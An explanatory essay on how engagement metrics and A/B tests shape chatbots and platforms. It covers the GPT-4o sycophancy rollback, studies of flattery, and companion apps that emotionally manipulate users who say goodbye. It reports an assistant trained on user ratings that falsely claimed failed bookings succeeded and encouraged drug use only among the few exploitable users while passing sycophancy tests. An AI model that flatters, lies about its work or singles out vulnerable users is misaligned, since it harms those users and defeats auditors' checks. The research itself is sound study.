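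An A/B test with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same in the test, so the test is a poor check on a model trained with the same kind of ratings.

Staff who specialise in model behaviour also tried the model by hand, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few subjective impressions. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call."

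OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT started to praise bad ideas, validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, a collection from Willison's blog, shows that the change replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

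In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It published a fuller account on 2 May, with changes to the launch process. Behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good. This change matters most for the April case, because it allows a tester's judgement to stop a release despite good A/B results. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

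### What employees told the *New York Times*

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected. Until then the company had cared about whether its demonstrations impressed people, and they didn't see why it mattered how many people used them. By April 2025, according to the article, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

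According to the anonymous employees, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best results on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

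This conflicts with OpenAI's account, in which hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be literally true if the discussion on Slack took place outside the formal tests. But OpenAI describes testers who sensed a problem without identifying it, while the employees say the testers did identify it and the metrics outweighed their judgment. OpenAI also lists patterns of use among the things an A/B test measures, but doesn't mention that more people came back to HH each day.

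The article and OpenAI also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI said it had restored a version with more balanced replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, the late March update, and point out that GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, the rollback removed the most sycophantic version and left a milder one as the default for months.

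The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it can't explain a series of cases that lasted through the spring and summer. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't show how many would have become ill anyway either, since it includes people who were already ill when they opened the app.

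### Whether people prefer an assistant that agrees with them

The employees' account implies that flattery brings people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot built from GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

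In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, people who talked to the agreeable version of the assistant were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The results that would interest a product team favoured the agreeable version. Participants rated its replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

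However, the experiment compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one and didn't include a balanced one that would acknowledge fair points on either side. People might have liked a balanced chatbot just as much as the supportive one, so the experiment can't show how many users a company would lose by making its assistant honest. It also measured what people said they would do after one conversation. The A/B test of HH tracked what people did, but HH differed from the other candidates in many ways besides flattery.

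In the other two experiments, participants read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the writer, then read a reply. Agreeable replies again made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends. Neither a warm, chatty style nor telling participants that a human had written the reply changed this effect. A company probably can't solve the problem by making its assistant sound less friendly.

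Asking users directly might not reveal the problem either. Participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one. The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, and users may not notice what a reply leaves out.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models from several companies agreed with users in this way. Given 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer at fault, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

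### Earlier experiments on training from users' reactions

Before the GPT-4o episode, two research teams studied what happens when a company optimises a chatbot for users' reactions. Both used models much weaker than today's, so their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on past conversations from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself received no further training.

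For thirty days, the team compared groups of new users with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have stayed after a month, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. The margins of error on retention were around 4.5 percentage points, so the last two versions may not really differ in retention.

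Conversation length was a poor predictor of retention. Choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. Retention rose about twice as much when replies were chosen because people were unlikely to reject them, though conversations barely got longer. This is hard to see from the paper's abstract, which links the 30% gain in retention to conversations up to 70% longer. The version with that gain lengthened conversations by only 17% in the thirty-day test.

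Explicit ratings were less useful than either kind of behaviour. About 84% of Chai users' ratings were four stars out of four, so a top rating carried little information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings produced no clear increase in conversation length, while one used only to avoid one-star replies increased length by 8.7%. This fits OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down is informative. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off, and their preprint has placeholders where some results should be.

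*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the assistant's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on those ratings and collected new conversations.

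In one setting, a simulated user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users said they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for supporting them. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

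The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. This scores better than encouraging no one, and also better than encouraging everyone, because most users would give harmful encouragement a thumbs-down.

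Behaviour this narrow is hard to detect. An auditor who checked conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the 2% affected. Standard tests for sycophancy include no such users, and the model scored about the same on them after training as before.

The attempted remedies only partly worked. The harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data, and the extra examples improved the model's test scores, which made it look safer than it was. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking people out of travelling.

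Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The GPT-4o update is the closest real case since then. It supports the general concern that user ratings can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but neither OpenAI nor its employees reported that the model had singled out vulnerable people. A model needs some information about people to single them out. The paid raters whom companies traditionally use are mostly anonymous to the model, but an assistant with a memory may have a good deal of information about the users who rate its responses.

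### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or ads. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what such apps do when a user tries to leave in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked three sets of chatbot conversations and found that people said some form of goodbye in 12% to 23% of them. A company that detects these goodbyes can tell when a user is about to leave.

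The team then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's answer was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
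| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's 37% figure is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31%. De Freitas and his co-authors take this as evidence that an app's purpose influences its behaviour, which is plausible but rests on one app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they also chatted with popular characters, some of which may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way. The audit can't show whether a company trained its app for longer sessions or hosts melodramatic characters.

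In an experiment to test whether the tactics work, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie's answer depended on which group they were in. Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
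| Has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Objects that it's too soon to leave | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite farewell. The promise of one more thing drew the most messages, so a team that judged replies by that number would choose it. People wrote more after that reply because they were curious, and in all the manipulative groups they also wrote more because they were angry. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra use. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people were only being polite.

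A final experiment found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. A company tracking retention over months might therefore reject some tactics that a company counting messages would keep. But people saying they intend to leave is weaker evidence than people leaving. And appealing to curiosity, the most effective tactic, drew a negative reaction in only about 4% of the conversations that followed.

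### What a month of use did to 981 people

OpenAI and researchers at MIT ran a longer study before the April episode. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

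*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, reports that the engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral voice or text. People who had personal conversations were lonelier, but at moderate levels of use they were less dependent on the chatbot. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, particularly among heavy users, so a company can't assume that practical questions are safe.

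People who used the chatbot for longer each day had worse outcomes. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation but not the amount of use beyond the study's requirements. Lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. The result is still a problem for anyone who measures success in minutes or messages, because users who were doing worse would have counted as more successful.

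A separate analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found few signs of emotional engagement in most conversations. Such signs were common only within a small group of the heaviest voice mode users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The researchers warned that platform-wide averages could hide effects on a group that small.

The safety researchers concluded from the study that people in very long sessions should be encouraged to take breaks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, then adopted it after reports of severe effects on some users.

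### OpenAI's goals after the rollback

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI introduced the break reminders and wrote that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. In the same post, OpenAI referred to the April update and said it had changed how it used feedback. It wanted to measure whether ChatGPT was useful in the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." It also planned to have ChatGPT help people think through decisions such as whether to end a relationship, instead of telling them what to do.

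But OpenAI still treated return visits as a sign of usefulness. This doesn't contradict the remark about time, since a person can return every day for a two-minute answer. It does mean the company relied on a measure that, according to the employees, had favoured HH.

GPT-5, the new default model that month, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In a comparison by the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let people choose a friendlier personality.

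That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who could read OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company aims to help users thrive, and repeated that people coming back to ChatGPT shows that it is useful.

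A company can reach such a target in different ways. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time opened it on three days a week. That would be about 343 million users on an average day. OpenAI could raise that number by 5% by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by getting every existing user to open ChatGPT on one extra day about every seven weeks. Existing users might come back more often because ChatGPT had become more useful or because it had become more flattering, and the number of daily users would be the same in both cases.

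When OpenAI announced ads, it still said that time spent was not a goal. But its earlier argument, that people will subscribe if ChatGPT helps them, doesn't apply to someone who never subscribes and sees an ad on each visit. OpenAI can now earn money from that person's return visits whether or not the previous visit helped them.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to the Indian Express, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. A small group could still account for much of the use. If 98.5% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1.5% spent 200, the average would be just under 13 minutes, and the small group would account for nearly a quarter of the total time.

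OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show that the reminders work. If 40% of equally long conversations would pause or end within five minutes without a reminder, the reminders made a difference in fewer than one in ten.

On the same day, Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls that OpenAI introduced in August. Using more than a dozen test accounts, the group found that the system often alerted parents late, or not at all, when a teenager's account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also didn't reliably suggest a crisis line. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then.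 Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and none produced a timely alert. A test this small can't show how often the alerts fail, but the criticism concerns a risk that average minutes can't measure, because a dangerous conversation may be short.

### Anthropic's position and figures

Anthropic wrote in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that Claude should speak frankly, like a knowledgeable friend, and avoid "fostering excessive engagement." To see how well Claude did, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from unique users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude pushed back when appropriate, held its position under pressure, and kept its praise in proportion to merit.

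It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users also challenged Claude's assessment more often when discussing relationships. Across all subjects, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

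These rates aren't comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found. The Reddit posts in their study all came from people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, whereas Anthropic examined ordinary requests, and agreeing with the user may have been right in many of those.

Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways people push back. Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model. The reward in this part of the training was therefore based on those principles rather than on users' approval. Anthropic used conversations that people had submitted through the thumbs feedback buttons to test the new models, because they contained real examples of sycophancy.

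In that test, a new model had to continue a conversation in which an older one had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. It also didn't know what people did after the conversations. Claude models both took part in the conversations and graded them, so the grader may have missed kinds of flattery that the models share.

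## How experiments decide what gets released

An A/B test can isolate the effect of a single change by giving it to one of two randomly chosen groups of users. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the change is almost certainly the cause. Anthropic couldn't isolate a single change when it compared two Claude models, because the models differed in many ways. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) brings together what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities know about A/B tests. It estimates that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 of them a year.

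### One launch decision

The engineers at the invented evening app want the next video to start automatically when one ends. They pick two million users at random and give a randomly chosen half of them the new version, so the two groups should be alike in age, habits and everything else, apart from small random differences.

The team's launch metric is minutes per user per day, and its guardrail metric is the number of deleted accounts. The test runs for two weeks so that it includes each day of the week twice. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical test lasts between three days and three months. A social media company may need less than a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book.

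Before looking at the results, the team agrees to release the new version if minutes rise by more than the margin of error and deletions don't.

| | Old version | New version | Difference | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per user per day | 30.00 | 30.15 | +0.15 | ±0.11 |
| Accounts deleted | 5,000 | 5,100 | +100 | ±200 |

The margin for minutes comes from a standard formula, where s is the standard deviation of users' daily minutes (here 40) and n is the number of users in each group:

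margin = 1.96 × s × √(2 / n)

With a million users in each group, the test can detect a gain of nine seconds a day. The 100 extra deletions fall within the margin of error, so the team attributes them to chance and releases the change. But the test has not ruled out harm. The true effect could be anything from 100 fewer deletions to 300 more.

Managers don't have to follow such a rule. Sigerson and colleagues describe test results as one of several inputs, alongside judgements about drawbacks and benefits that the metrics don't measure. OpenAI's managers faced this choice with GPT-4o, when the A/B test looked good but some testers were uneasy.

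### How small launches add up

In the app's next test, the control group will already have autoplay, because it is now part of the standard product. Each test compares a change with the latest release, so no test compares the product with its version from a year ago.

Suppose the team makes thirty such launches in a year. Each adds 0.5% to minutes and really does cause 100 more deletions per million users in any two-week period. By the end of the year, minutes are up 16% and deletions have risen from 5,000 to 8,000 per million users, although every launch probably passed its guardrail.

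Something the team doesn't measure can change even more. Suppose outings make up 40% of the app's suggestions, and each launch cuts that share by a fiftieth because videos add more minutes of use. After thirty launches, outings make up about 22%. Nobody at the company decided to shift the app from outings toward videos, and the shift wouldn't have appeared in any of the thirty test reports.

Some changes will also be released by chance. With a 95% margin of error, a change that has no effect on the launch metric still has a 1 in 40 chance of looking like a clear improvement. A company that tests 10,000 such changes would release about 250 of them, and users would be exposed to any other effects those changes have.

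A company can compare launch rules by their combined effect across many tests instead of judging one launch at a time. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests of changes meant to raise engagement to estimate how much several launch rules would have added to its main metric. Netflix adopted a new proxy metric as a result and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. This method finds the rule that most improves the main metric. It wouldn't have revealed the problem with outings in the evening app example, because that app's main metric doesn't count them.

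### Why a short test can mislead

People often try a feature because it is new. The specialists at the workshop agreed that these novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data. At Pinterest, a badge (typically the small number on an app's icon) raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.

Other effects build up slowly. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the rest follows the same curve, then after t days:

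effect so far = final effect × (1 − 0.5^(t/30))

After 14 days, 28% of the final effect has appeared. A team that averages over the two weeks would measure only about 15%. A change that eventually reduces daily users by 1% would look like a 0.15% loss, which a guardrail metric could easily miss.

Effects that reverse direction over time are rarer. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. But Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the exceptions, and these changes matter a good deal to users.

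| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from one group's ranking, including those against clickbait | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

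If they had relied only on early results, YouTube would have gone back to promoting trashy videos and Facebook would have dropped its quality signals. It is hard to say how many companies have made such mistakes. Sigerson and colleagues admit that systematic public evidence is scarce, because long tests are expensive and companies mostly reserve them for major changes.

A test can also miss effects on people outside it. Publishers and political parties said they adapted their posts after Facebook changed everyone's feed in 2018, but they would have had little reason to adapt to a test on 1% of users. Even Facebook's two-year comparison could not detect such adaptation, because both groups would have seen the adapted posts.

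Short tests also include too many heavy users. Someone who opens the app every day will appear in a two-week test, while someone who opens it on one random day a month has a 47% chance of appearing.

Finally, an average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose autoplay makes evenings slightly better for 99% of the app's users, by 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The other 1% can't stop watching, sleep badly and lose 5 points. The average change is:

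0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 5 = +0.049

Suppose a feature leaves 10,000 of the one million people in a test group much worse off, but a survey of the whole group still shows a tiny improvement. The viewing logs would be even more misleading. If each of those 10,000 people watches 15 more minutes a day and nobody else changes, average viewing rises by 0.15 minutes a day, which is the entire gain that led the team to release the feature.

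The team could split the results by type of user, but it would have to choose the right split. If all 10,000 are among the 50,000 people who use the app after midnight, the average for that group is −0.92, which is easy to spot. A split by country might show nothing. Checking a hundred groups would also produce about five false alarms at the usual threshold. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a method for scoring how reliable a proxy metric is and looking for groups in which the metric fails. To use it here, the company would still need some record of how people's evenings went.

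### How Google measured what users learn

People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising team measured this "ads blindness".

Running a test for longer was not enough to measure the slow change in users' habits, because a page with more ads gets more clicks immediately, and this effect is much larger. It also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so it changed the experiment.

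One solution was a "post-period", in which Google showed both groups the same ads again after a test that might last several months. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. But the team had no results until the test was over.

To track how users learned as it happened, Google added another group that saw the new ads for only one day. Each day it picked a new group from people who normally saw the old ads. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of page and differed only in which ads they were used to.

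In this invented example, the usual results page has two ads and the test page has three.

| Group | Ads on the page | Chance of a click on each | Clicks per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to two ads, sees two | 2 | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Used to two ads, sees three for one day | 3 | 2.0% | 6.0 |
| Used to three ads, sees three | 3 | 1.3% | 3.9 |

In a short test, adding a third ad would raise clicks from 4.0 to 6.0, which would support adding it. Clicks would then fall to 3.9 as people learned to click on ads less often. In the long run, Google would show 50% more ads and get slightly fewer clicks than with two.

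*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports ten real tests of changes to the number or ranking of ads. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. That willingness depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, including the pages the ads led to. Google used these results to build a metric that predicts long-run effects from short-run data. It changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to quality, and it cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years. The paper reports that the cut was good for both users and the business.

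The study has some weaknesses. Google recognised people by their cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, so anyone who deleted them dropped out of the long-term groups. The team argues that such dropouts wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the results so well. The study also had few data points, since each one took about three months to collect. Even three months may be too short for some services. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year.

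Google measured users' willingness to click on ads, which matters to it commercially. It had a reason to show fewer ads because annoyed users clicked less. If users had disliked the extra ads but kept clicking, the same study would have supported keeping them.

### Two tests at Facebook

Facebook ran a test for more than a year in which some people received only the notifications it judged relevant to them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these people spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. A team using time spent as its launch metric would have rejected the change after a two-week test. One plausible explanation, similar to ads blindness, is that people who get fewer pointless notifications pay more attention to the rest.

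Instagram later changed the model it used to decide which notifications to send. The previous model favoured notifications that people were likely to click, which can be wasteful. For example, a notification might raise one person's chance of opening the app today from 90% to 92%, and another's from 10% to 25%. The first person may well be more likely to click, but the notification has a much larger effect on whether the second opens the app. Meta (2022) reported that choosing recipients by this effect let Instagram send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

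*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes tests of a change to Facebook's feed. The company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated "bad". Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often.

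After a Facebook team tested demoting objectionable posts, it wrote in an internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that covered more posts but demoted each less strongly. Facebook approved that version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the employees who had spoken to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of removing harmful content, denied that Facebook had shelved two other proposed features because they reduced use. Neither reply contradicts the internal summary, because Osborne was talking about time spent rather than sessions, and Rosen was talking about different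 features. Osborne also denied only that time spent is ever the sole reason for a change, so the effect on use could still be the deciding one.

Roose and his co-authors don't report how long the tests ran. Sessions might have recovered within a year, as time spent did when Facebook sent fewer notifications, or stayed lower if people open Facebook partly for posts they disapprove of. Facebook could have found out by keeping the stronger demotion for a small group.

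### Keeping some users on an older version

A holdout is a group of users whom a company keeps on an older version for months to measure slow effects. That version can leave out one feature or all of a team's launches. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms typically decide on launches after one to two weeks but judge teams against a holdout over six to twelve months.

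A holdout often shows a smaller total gain than the launch reports add up to. Teams release the changes with the best measured results, and measurement error tends to have favored those changes, which is another case of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If the true effects of the changes a team tries average zero and vary about as much as the measurement error, the thirty launches would raise minutes by about 8% instead of 16%. A holdout also compares the product with last year's version, so the evening app's team could see the increase in deletions.

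Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed. Since 2016, Twitter users kept on such a feed have viewed about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In one Facebook experiment, a partly chronological feed had reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the experiment ended. In a separate Facebook experiment in 2020, the reduction averaged 20% over three months. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but ten days was clearly too short to show the full effect in the first.

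Some holdouts last for years. A registry entry, *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes one at Facebook in which a random group saw no ads in the feed. It lists a start date of July 2013 and an end date of June 2025.

Engineers have to maintain old software for holdout groups, and if the new version is better, the company is withholding it from some of its users. When a holdout covers thirty launches, the company can't tell from it which of them caused the harm. The company also has to wait a year to measure effects after a year.

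### Predicting the long run from the first two weeks

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that long delays can lead researchers to favour whatever they can evaluate quickly, as an earlier study found with cancer drugs. The surrogate index estimates a long-run result without waiting for it. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) define it as a person's expected long-run outcome, given her short-run outcomes and what was known about her beforehand.

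A company learns that relationship from past users, then applies it to a new test. In the simplest version, with two short-run outcomes:

predicted long-run effect = b₁ × change in outcome 1 + b₂ × change in outcome 2

Suppose that in the evening app's records, each extra day of use in a two-week period is associated with 2 extra days of use in the sixth month, and each extra tap on "not interested" is associated with 0.5 fewer days. A new version raises days of use by 0.04 and taps by 0.06. The predicted effect in the sixth month is 2 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.06, or +0.05 days per user.

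The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the new version affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run outcomes in the index. If so, among people with the same background and the same outcomes in the first two weeks, knowing who had the new version should not help the company predict the sixth month. But if autoplay also causes regret that the app doesn't record, and that regret lowers the long-run outcome by 0.08 days, the true effect is −0.03 days even though the predicted effect was positive. Statisticians call this error in sign the surrogate paradox.

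This assumption is especially doubtful when a change is permanent. Autoplay will still be running in the third month, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that its later effects can't all result from what happened in the first two weeks.

The past relationship also has to hold in the new test, an assumption called comparability. One specialist at the workshop described how a team could break it. People who are active after 7 days may tend to be active after 60, but if the team starts sending a notification every 7 days, it will raise activity at day 7 without creating the habit that keeps people active at day 60.

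The relationship may not be causal even in the old data. People with plenty of free time use an app more both this week and in six months. If free time accounts for half of the link between early and later use in the example, the predicted gain shrinks from 0.05 days to 0.01.

A company usually can't check surrogacy with the data it uses to build the index, because the past records don't include the new version and the new test doesn't yet have long-run results. Athey and her co-authors therefore tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment whose long-run results were already known. They used the first six quarters of data to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and came close to the true result. They suggest building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

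Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, ran a similar check at Netflix. The tests covered 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms. The researchers predicted each version's 63-day result from the first 14 days of the same metric, then compared it with the actual result. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

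That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no clear effect for 86.5% of versions and the 63-day results showed none for 79%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions.

Of every 100 versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, it would have launched 65 based on the index and missed the other 35. Using the index, it would also have launched about 17 versions that were not clearly better after 63 days, but none that were clearly worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed launches by running about 53% more tests, which is feasible if each takes two weeks instead of two months.

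This is good evidence that two-week results can substitute for two-month results at Netflix. The prediction was fairly easy, though, because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it. Sixty-three days is also too short to detect some of the reversals at other companies. YouTube's watch time had recovered by three months, and Facebook's quality signals were still reducing activity after one month, but the effect had reversed after two years.

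*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical of the index. It tests surrogacy and comparability together on 196 experiments at the food delivery company DoorDash, assuming a linear relationship. If both held, the effects of new versions should have followed the same trend over time as the control groups' overall results. They didn't, and the chance of a mismatch that large would have been about 1 in 40,000 if both had held. The test can't show which assumption failed.

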